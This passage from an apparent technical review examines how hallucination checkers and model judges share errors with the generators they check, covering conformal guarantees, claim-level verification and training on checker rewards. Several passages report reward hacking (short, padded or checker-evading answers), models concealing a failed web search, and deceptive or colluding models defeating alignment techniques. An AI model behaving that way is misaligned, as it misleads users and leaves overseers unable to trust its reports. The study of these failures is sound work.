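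A misleading pattern in the training text can defeat several kinds of check at once. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the names in the question and answer appear together. As this association grew stronger, models' stated confidence rose and their answers became more consistent across samples, even when they were wrong. For the strongest associations, most hallucination detectors did barely better than chance. In these tests, the same association undermined both stated confidence and agreement across samples as signals of accuracy.

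The overlap is especially harmful when the checker resembles the generator. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh conversation that did not say which model had written the answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work.

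Judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model was 0.84 on average and remained significant after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent against 41 percent.

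Search results are another source of error that the generator and checker can share. A checker that reads the same faulty digest as the generator will find support for the false claim, even if the two models have nothing else in common. Giving the checker its own search helps only if it finds documents that are not based on the digest.

The checker may also copy the generator's reasoning. Suppose the generator writes that the 2011 ruling covers homes because it mentions a "tenant". A checker that reads this explanation may look for the word, find it and approve, whereas one that reads only the ruling might notice that it concerns a shop. In a related result, the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment solved fewer problems themselves once they had a critic's arguments. Hiding the generator's reasoning removes this influence but not the similarity between the models. Asking judges to write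 out their own reasoning does not remove that similarity either, and in Kohli's experiment doing so raised the error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

### Shared failure modes in alignment

Research on AI alignment faces the same problem with higher stakes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the techniques always fail together.

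They then ask which conditions would make each of seven techniques fail. One is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, and another is that a model learns early in training to hide its aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions in their table, and all five also threaten training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization. Combining these three methods would therefore add less protection than combining three that fail independently.

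Debate and representation engineering, which changes activations linked to concepts such as honesty, make a better pair. Debate might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering does not depend on debaters, though it may miss early deception. Both methods need good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations, so neither is a backup for the other if it does not. They may also be hard to combine, since nobody has shown that debate training works in a leading general-purpose model.

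Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than measured failures. Some of their judgments are inconsistent. For instance, their table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text names both as risks. The analysis does not cover monitoring or retrieval.

The same method works for hallucination. If a falsehood is common in both training text and on the web, the generator can give it high confidence, search results can be full of it and a model judge can accept it, so all three safeguards may fail. The generator may also give high confidence to an invented case number, and a model judge may accept it, but a lookup in court records will not find it.

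### Choosing checkers that differ

A natural remedy is to use a checker from another model family, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this. Its checkers were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and strong reasoning models gained most from checkers in other families. But the gains were smaller for cross-family pairs whose models were more similar, so the benefit comes from differences in the models' behaviour, not simply from changing family.

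A developer has to measure how much two models' errors overlap, because brand can be a poor guide. In SynthAVE, errors were more correlated within families (0.53) than across them (0.34). In Kohli's panel, however, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99.8 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

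Pairing a strong model with a weak one lowers the correlation between their errors, but a low correlation can simply mean that the weaker judge makes many unrelated mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.07 between leading and small open models, compared with 0.44 among the six leading models. The leading models had an average error rate of 11 percent, and the small open models 34 percent. These figures imply that another leading model would repeat about half of a leading judge's errors, while a small open model would repeat about 43 percent. The small model would also contradict about a third of the leading judge's correct verdicts, compared with 6 percent for another leading model.

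Agreement between models can still be a good check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a majority vote among independently trained models can choose better answers than models trained to score reasoning steps, but its analysis predicts that this depends on how much the models' errors differ. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated an ideal case in which four checkers had separate blind spots and any one of them could reject an answer. The combined blind-spot rate fell from 76 to 40 percent, short of the roughly 24 percent predicted by multiplying the checkers' rates, which assumes that they fail independently.

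Another option is to combine checkers that work in different ways. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether a passage supports a claim, with each of three language models. When the two agreed, they were right on 78 to 91 percent of scientific claims, more often than either alone. The classifier was sometimes right when the language model was wrong. But the combined system labeled 64 to 72 percent of claims "not enough evidence", compared with 48 to 64 percent for the language models alone. The correct share was 50 percent.

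A deterministic comparison with the source differs even more from the generator, because a program that looks up a case number was not trained on the generator's training text. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) separates the two approaches with synthetic records, such as the status of a warehouse order. Each record's true value is random, so a model that sees only three earlier reports, which may be wrong, has no other way to find it, while a program can copy it from the record. The program still depends on the record being right, and it can check only facts that it can match exactly.

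### Guarantees that do not need independence

Some methods avoid the assumption of independence altogether. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, divide an error budget between retrieval and answering. Suppose a law firm wants the right answer to be among those the system returns at least 90 percent of the time. It can allow retrieval to fail in 5 percent of cases and answering in another 5 percent. Whether or not the failures are related,

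P(retrieval or answering fails) ≤ P(retrieval fails) + P(answering fails) ≤ 10%

Independence would give 9.75 percent, so doing without it costs almost nothing here.

TRAQ keeps each stage within its budget through conformal prediction, which sets a threshold using questions with known answers. With 300 such questions and a budget of 5 percent, it ranks the known best passages from best to worst by how well they match their questions, and uses the 286th score as the threshold. For a new question, it keeps every passage that matches at least that well. The language model then writes 30 answers from each passage. TRAQ groups the answers by meaning and returns every group that meets a similar threshold.

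The guarantee therefore covers a set of answers rather than a single one, so a lawyer would still have to find the right answer in the set. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, TRAQ returned five names, which included James Mason, the correct answer, but also Judy Garland herself. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 percent, the sets contained an average of about 6 to 13 different meanings per question, depending on the dataset.

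The guarantee also holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the examples, the best passage is among the top 20 results, and at least one of the 30 answers is right. Li and colleagues kept only test questions that met the last two conditions, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary questions meet them.

Adding error budgets suits stages that must all succeed, but it does not justify multiplying the miss rates of two checks on the same answer. If each check misses 20 percent of errors and the correlation between their misses is unknown, we can only be sure that the pair misses no more than 20 percent. In the example, as many as 200 errors could still escape, the same number as with one check.

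A developer can get a tighter guarantee by calibrating the layers together. *PASC* (2026) does this for systems with several stages. The paper notes that separate guarantees for each stage do not give the whole system a guarantee at the same level, and that adding the error budgets is safe but ignores how the failures overlap. PASC instead takes the worst score across the stages for each example and sets one threshold for it, so the calibration data reflect any correlation between the stages.

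Such guarantees often make answers less complete. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) removes claims that fall below a calibrated threshold, and a stricter target leaves fewer claims or none. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that the calibration data can stop being representative when the generator changes or people phrase their questions differently. The firm would then need new labelled examples.

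### A test that would settle the question

To settle whether the layers fail independently, researchers could count the errors that escape every layer of a real system and compare that count with the number independence predicts. They could take 2,000 random questions from actual users and run every check on every answer, even those an earlier check has blocked. Experts would then label all the answers, including those that passed. If 200 answers are wrong and two checks each miss 40 of them, independence predicts that both checks will miss 8 of the same errors. If their misses had a correlation of 0.375, both would miss 20, and if they missed exactly the same errors, both would miss 40.

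Labelling 2,000 answers would cost at least $35,000 at the rate paid to the freelancers in *Confirmation bias*, and legal experts would cost more. It would be cheaper to start by counting the errors that both of HALO's checks missed in the 2,700 responses that already have labels. This would also test Răduță and colleagues' proposal to block an answer when either check flags it.

Retrieval and abstention change the answer instead of judging it, so they need a different comparison. Researchers could run the same questions through eight versions of the system, with retrieval, abstention and checking each switched on or off. For each version, they would count the false answers and the correct answers lost. If retrieval alone leaves half of the errors and abstention alone leaves 40 percent, the two together should leave 20 percent if they fail independently.

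The results should also distinguish invented cases, misread rulings and outdated law, because an average correlation can hide a shared weakness. Hossain and colleagues created such a weakness in a group of judges, some of which tended to favour a response because of its position. They reversed the reference labels where those judges agreed. As they reversed more labels, majority verdicts became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. If most of the errors that get through are misread rulings, a second citation lookup will not stop them, however independent it is.

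## Does access to evidence make a checker reliable?

A checker that can open the cited ruling does not have to rely on what it learned in training. But it can still go wrong when finding the right document, comparing it with the answer or reaching a verdict.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so most of these checkers split it into single claims. Suppose a model tells the lawyer: "A landlord who knowingly accepts late rent cannot evict the tenant for that delay. An appeals court established this in 2011, in a case about a flat. Every later decision has followed it."

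The second sentence contains three claims, about the court, the year and the property, so the answer has five claims. The checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Every later decision has followed it" becomes "Every later decision has followed the 2011 appeals court ruling on late rent", because "it" would not identify the ruling in a search query. The checker then searches for evidence on each claim, reads the results and assigns a label.

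| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord who knowingly accepts late rent cannot evict the tenant for that delay | The ruling states this rule | Supported |
| An appeals court established the rule | The ruling names the court | Supported |
| The court ruled in 2011 | The ruling carries that date | Supported |
| The case concerned a flat | The ruling describes a shop | Contradicted |
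| Every later decision has followed the ruling | Four decisions follow it, but no complete list exists | Undecided |

Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 3/5 or 60 percent. This counts the undecided claim as a failure. A checker that excludes undecided claims would compute 3/4, or 75 percent, from the same labels.

A model could reach perfect precision by giving only the first sentence. Some checkers therefore also measure coverage, the share of the desired information that the answer contains. A simple version sets a number K of supported claims that a reader would want and compares it with the number S that the answer has:

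coverage = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

With K = 6, the answer has 50 percent coverage and an F1@6 of about 55 percent. The first sentence alone would have 100 percent precision but 17 percent coverage, for an F1@6 of 29 percent. The full answer scores higher even though it describes a case about a shop as one about a flat. The lawyer's client rents a flat, so this error matters more to her than the court and the year together, but every claim counts equally in the score.

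### From FActScore to search agents

Sewon Min and colleagues made this method popular with *FActScore* (2023). For an answer y with the set of claims A and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over only the prompts it answers, so a model can raise its score by abstaining often or saying little. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method, which are that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. The last assumption nearly holds for an encyclopedia but not for the open web.

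In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with Google Search in a checker called SAFE. They tested it on LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and introduced F1@K, a metric that rewards coverage. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. They examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right on about 93 percent of the claims. This is an upper estimate, because people and checkers can share mistakes. The disagreements also show that low agreement with people does not always mean a checker is bad.

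Newer checkers try to search less and split answers better. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to do every step of the check. The model rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same person or thing. It searches for a group only if at least one claim in it has medium or low confidence, and one search can serve the whole group. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting answers adds noise and that a fixed claim size doesn't suit every sentence. Their system represents a sentence as a graph of its elements, checks simple sentences whole and splits only complex ones. This improved verification with all five models they tried.

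### What evidence adds to a judgement

The debates described so far mostly gave the judge arguments, but Akbir Khan and colleagues added evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models debated a question about a long story that the judge could not see. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if its exact words appeared there. With only the question and two possible answers, model judges were right 48 percent of the time and human judges 60 percent. After a debate, model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent.

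Some of this gain comes from seeing parts of the story. The opponent helped too, because judges in the same study did worse with a single consultant than with a debate, even though the consultant could also quote. A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. For example, a debater could quote "acceptance of rent bars eviction" from a passage where a court summarizes the tenant's argument. The opponent can then quote the next sentence, where the court rejects that argument. A checker that works alone has to notice the rejection itself.

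A direct comparison of models with and without web search is less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models' macro-F1 more than tripled on average. This suggests that finding and choosing the right page is a large part of the difficulty. It does not show that models weigh raw evidence well, because the summaries nearly state the verdict.

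People with access to evidence are not very reliable either. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* still misjudged about a quarter of the answers after researching them online. Researchers often validate automatic checkers against labels from people like these freelancers.

The choice of source also affects the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE to save money. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The team concluded that the change had little effect, but the correlation was lower for the unsupported claims, which a checker is meant to find.

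### Judges with the document in front of them

If search is the main difficulty, a checker that already has the right document should do well. The FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), allows a test of this. It has four parts, each scored by model judges, and a model's overall score is the average of the four. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in December 2025, at 68.8.

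The evidence that judges receive varies by part. In the two short-question parts, one answered from memory and the other with search, a judge compares the response with a known correct answer. For questions about images, it uses a human-written list of facts. In the grounding part, a model writes a long response from a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and two judges decide whether the document supports every claim in it. Cheng and colleagues use judges from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own output.

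To choose the judges, the team compared several models' judgments with human ratings of 320 responses. The published percentages imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The table shows the resulting counts for the current judges and the three from the first edition.

| Judge | Edition | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
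| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 |

The current judges catch far more ungrounded responses than the old ones did, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed half of them and GPT-5 missed a third. More than half of each judge's rejections were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human ratings in 76 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 72 percent, while approving every response would have matched them in 79 percent. Some of these errors may be mistakes by the human raters. A single unsupported claim also makes a whole response count as ungrounded, so one mistake in checking a long response can make a judge's verdict wrong.

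These errors affect the published scores. On this sample, people accepted 79 percent of responses, while the first edition's judges would have accepted 86 percent on average and the current ones accept 70 percent. The leaderboard's margins of error for grounding scores, about two or three points, are too small to account for a bias of this size. Rankings may still be sound if the judges are about equally strict with every model.

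The judge for image questions, which had a list of facts to compare against, did better. It caught 78 percent of the contradictions that people marked, and 63 percent of the contradictions it flagged were real. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but judging should be easier when someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

FACTS also guards against answers that avoid errors by saying almost nothing. A model asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges. The document supports this, so precision is perfect. The judges therefore also decide whether a response addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

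### How OpenAI grades ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI uses a checker with web access to measure hallucination in ordinary use. According to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this grading model looks for factual errors in OpenAI models' answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The company reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error.

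When OpenAI introduced this grader with GPT-5, it had people independently assess the same claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The next table gives the results with browsing, from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
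|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer errors than o3 and gave nearly as many correct claims, so it did not improve by saying much less. It made about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, but fewer than five in 100 responses contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

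The last figures that separate answers with and without browsing date from December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. According to the system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five fields, including law. In *HalluHard*, about a third of the same model's legal claims failed even with search. *HalluHard* has harder questions and also fails claims with flawed citations, whereas OpenAI's grader checks for factual errors.

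The card charts its results for all topics together, and two secondary sources give numbers. *GPT‑5.2*, a blog post by stephenvantran (2025), relays Mashable's figures, which are apparently for answers without browsing. Aigazine gives lower figures for responses with a major error and does not mention browsing, but its figures probably come from answers with browsing on. If both readings are right and both sets of figures count responses, the rates compare as follows.

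| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

Browsing would then remove 31 to 57 percent of the responses with major errors. Part of this apparent reduction may only reflect agreement between the generator and the grader, since both can rely on the same faulty web page.

Figures from different system cards are not comparable. In the first test, 4.5 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, and in December, according to Aigazine, 1.1 percent were. Yet the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8 to 7.3 percent. A change in the prompts, the grader or how the grader splits answers into claims could explain this better than a change in the model. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5.2 also vary. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported 30 percent fewer responses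 with errors than for GPT-5.1, with reasoning effort at its maximum, but in the system card it called GPT-5.2 on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also said in the announcement that other models detected the errors and may be wrong themselves.

If the grader flags 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2's claims, as Aigazine reports, it cannot be wrongly rejecting much more than 0.8 percent of the true ones, but it could be missing an unknown number of false ones. OpenAI could estimate that number by having experts review 1,000 claims that the grader accepted. If they found ten errors, the true error rate would be about 1.8 percent, more than twice the measured rate. When a doctor reviewed accepted claims from Masimov and colleagues' cardiology system, the estimated error rate nearly doubled.

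OpenAI's later system cards, for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, use a different test. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use, and it does not compare results with and without browsing.

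In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that such a test slightly favours any new model, because its cases are ones an older model failed. The test also includes only errors that a user noticed. It would leave out an invented precedent that the lawyer believed, so it provides the least evidence about the errors people most need a checker to catch.

### Where checkers with evidence still fail

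Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide an error. Suppose the generator takes a rule from a case about a shop and facts from a case about a flat, and presents them as one decision. If the checker tests "a court stated this rule" and "a court decided a case about a flat" separately, it will find support for both. Naming the case in every claim would expose the mistake.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of claims in a response. *EAVer*'s training data contain 19,334 decisions on claims in 1,447 responses, or about 13 per response. If a checker had a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others, it would reject at least one claim in about half of all fully correct responses of that length.

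Skipping searches carries a different risk. A checker that follows *EAVer*'s rule does not search for evidence on a group of claims when it is highly confident in them. If it confidently holds the same false belief as the generator, it will approve the claim without searching, even though a single search might have revealed the error.

The search can also fail. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions that needed browsing while its browsing tool returned only errors, and recorded deceptive behaviour in 9.1 percent of cases. In a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search ten times as often as Astra did. These models were answering questions, but a checker built on such a model could also report a verdict as though it had searched, which a reader could detect from a log of the pages it opened.

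When a search works but finds no evidence, the checker cannot tell a fabricated claim from a true new one. FActScore counts both as unsupported. A new scientific result may have no independent source for months, and a lawyer's original argument may never have one. Researchers tend to leave such cases out of their tests. *IUQ* (2026), for example, used only 50 LongFact prompts, chosen because their subjects have a Wikipedia entry. In FACTS, Cheng and colleagues dropped questions to be answered from memory if raters could not confirm the answers in Wikipedia. They also dropped search questions whose answers might change within five years. These exclusions make grading fair, but the resulting scores provide little information about performance on new, disputed or fast-changing subjects. Models with more knowledge than their supervisors will often produce work outside the tested range.

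Judges can also accept text that merely resembles the evidence. The current FACTS judges had the document and still approved a third to a half of the ungrounded responses. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the opposite weakness in a judge that looks for fabricated facts in simulated ChatGPT conversations. Many of this judge's objections are known to be wrong, which is partly why OpenAI gives little weight to an increase in that category.

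### Which questions suit such a checker

There is most reason to trust a checker on short factual questions with one stable answer that a good source states directly. For example, a simple program can often check the court, year and case number of a ruling against the record. On similar material, the best models now make few errors that a checker can find. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates between 0.6 and 5.7 percent for five models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore.

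Checkers are also useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Grader errors alone are unlikely to explain why 22.0 percent of o3's responses had a major error but only 4.8 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's did. Grader errors could easily explain a gap of one or two percentage points.

For long texts based on a document, a checker can help people decide what to read first. In the FACTS sample, 40 percent of the responses that GPT-5 rejected were ungrounded, compared with 11 percent of those it accepted. A reviewer with limited time should start with the rejected responses, but a law firm would still need to read the accepted ones before filing them.

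Little evidence supports trusting a checker when the answer depends on interpretation, on the absence of something or on unpublished knowledge. A checker can show the lawyer that the 2011 ruling concerned a shop, but perhaps no court has decided whether the rule also protects her client, who rents a flat.

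## Can a model be trained against a checker without learning to satisfy it falsely?

Developers can use a checker to block false answers, and they can also use its verdicts as a training reward so that the generator writes fewer of them. This combines the three lines of research most closely, because the checker consults documents, its verdicts change the model, and the model often learns to abstain. But training reinforces any answer that scores well, including wrong answers that the checker accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

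### How the training loop works

The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the checker scores each one against documents found by a search. As in the abstention experiments, training then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Another kind of checker, such as a debate judge, could also provide the score.

The simplest reward is precision, F/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of those claims that the documents support. If four answers to the lawyer's question have precisions of 100, 80, 60 and 40 percent, training reinforces the first two because they are above the average of 70 percent.

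Rewarding a model only for precision teaches it to say little. For example, a model might be able to make six claims about late rent, with independent 99, 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent chances of being right.

| Claims in the answer | Expected precision | Chance that all are right | Expected number of right claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surest one | 99% | 99% | 1.0 |
| The surest three | 95% | 85% | 2.8 |
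| All six | 77% | 16% | 4.6 |

The shortest answer gets the highest reward, although it leaves out most of what the lawyer wants to know. A reward for error-free answers favors short answers even more strongly.

When a checker finds fewer errors after training, the model may simply be making fewer errors, or it may also have learned to make errors the checker misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong before training, and the checker catches 240 of them and misses 60. After training, it catches 30. If it still misses 60, total errors have fallen from 300 to 90, although the checker now misses two thirds of them instead of a fifth. If it now misses 150, the model has partly learned to satisfy the checker falsely. The checker finds 30 errors in both cases, so only a different check can tell them apart.

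### Short, padded and irrelevant answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the verdicts of VeriScore, a claim-by-claim checker that uses Google Search. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. An answer like this can score well on both precision and detail. They therefore added a term for relevance:

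reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

B is 1 if a judge model chooses the answer over one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Rewarded in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
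|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for precision did not make answers less detailed here. One reason may be the 1 that Chen and colleagues added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single correct claim earns only 0.5, while 30 correct claims out of 30 earn 0.97. Adding the detail term improved both factual scores but made the answers worse and less relevant, because the model padded them with true but general statements.

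The relevance term fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points. The main model has λ = 0, so it gained 23 percent in supported claims without any reward for detail. Offline training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers reached nearly the same precision, 67.8 percent, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent, partly because it lacked the relevance term.

To test whether the gains were real, Chen and colleagues verified claims and judged relevance with different models in evaluation than in training, which guards against the quirks of one model. However, both versions of VeriScore split answers and search in much the same way, so a falsehood that many websites repeat could pass both. The team did not have people check the results because, they say, it would cost about $4 per answer. Checking 500 answers would therefore cost $2,000, which is small for a project that used 72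 high-end processors.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a factual score with rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length.

### Credit only for answers without a contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler method, in which a checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages saved in advance for that question. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so adding true statements cannot make up for a false one. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to rate how helpful answers are.

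| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Offline preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, the binary reward led to only slightly fewer errors than VeriScore, but it preserved helpfulness. The VeriScore baseline apparently lacked a relevance term, so the comparison does not show that the binary reward is better than Chen and colleagues' full formula.

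The model became more selective. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 to 13.6 claims on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 percent. These figures imply that it answered about 18 percent of all questions correctly, down from 20.

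Nothing in the reward itself favours a correct answer over "I don't know", since neither contradicts the documents. The model keeps answering because of a second term in the training objective:

objective = reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In one test, the model hacked the reward with very short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001, but its answers stayed informative when β was 0.003. The main experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so the best β probably depends on the model.

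Training also stopped if the score on any of ten benchmarks for other abilities fell by more than 10 percent. The average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2, but the benchmarks were no longer fully independent tests because they were used to decide when to stop training. With VeriScore as the reward, the AlpacaEval score fell by 23 percent, which the rule should have prevented unless the drop came between two saved versions of the model.

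A reward that penalizes only contradictions may give full credit to an invented precedent, because no document is likely to say that the case does not exist. The evaluation was stricter and counted every claim that the evidence did not support as wrong. It also used OpenAI's models instead of Qwen. Errors fell on this test too, so the model cannot have improved mainly by inventing claims that no page contradicts. However, the long answers were about people and other well-documented subjects, and a model might be more prone to invent legal citations.

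### Hiding the answer from the checker

A checker that reads an answer may look for passages that confirm it. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hiding the answer from the checker. One model acts as solver, proposer and checker. The solver answers a question from documents, and the proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question. The checker answers these questions from the documents alone, without seeing the solver's answer or the numbers in it. If the solver wrote that an appeals court ruled on late rent in 2011, the checker sees only a question such as "In what year did the appeals court rule on late rent?"

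The reward is 0 if all the checker's numbers match the solver's and −1 if any differ. To reduce random mistakes, the checker answers several times and the majority answer counts.

The checker cannot copy the solver's conclusion, but it is the same model and may misread a document in the same way. The question can also contain a false assumption, such as that the court was an appeals court. Li and colleagues trained the solver and checker together with a reward for agreement, so two matching errors earned as much reward as two correct readings.

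The checks also cover only numbers. They would catch a wrong year, but not an answer that says a case was about a flat when it was about a shop. The checker has nothing to dispute in an answer without numbers. The proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, and this decline was faster when the checker was trained too. Telling the proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but it does not ensure that the questions cover the riskiest claims.

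After training, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on RAGTruth and FaithBench, two tests of faithfulness to documents, rose from 55.2 to about 75 percent. Its score on the grounding part of FACTS rose from 57.1 to 85.2 percent after training on biomedical documents and to 80.1 percent after training on general ones. A much larger Qwen model from outside the training loop judged the answers. Li and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to report by its average score on these same benchmarks, so the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

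Questions with known answers better test whether agreement still indicated correctness, because training did not use those answers. Accuracy on three sets of questions that require several documents rose from 19.3 to 35.7 percent after biomedical training. Much of this gain may have little to do with checking facts, since training on an ordinary reward for answers that people prefer reached 44.7 percent. Adding MARCH to that training raised accuracy to 49.6 percent, a smaller gain but more convincing evidence that the signal stayed useful.

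### Reading the reward from inside the model

Searching for evidence on every claim is expensive, and the model's activations may already contain signs that it is guessing. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire turned such signs into a reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims made by Gemma-3-12B, then trained small probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. The documents found by search therefore affect the reward only through these labels, and the probes can't look up a ruling that Gemma never learned.

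One pair of probes finds claims and estimates whether they are hallucinations. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspicious claim, and another pair of probes scores its retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and substance. Over 300 training steps, computing rewards this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search.

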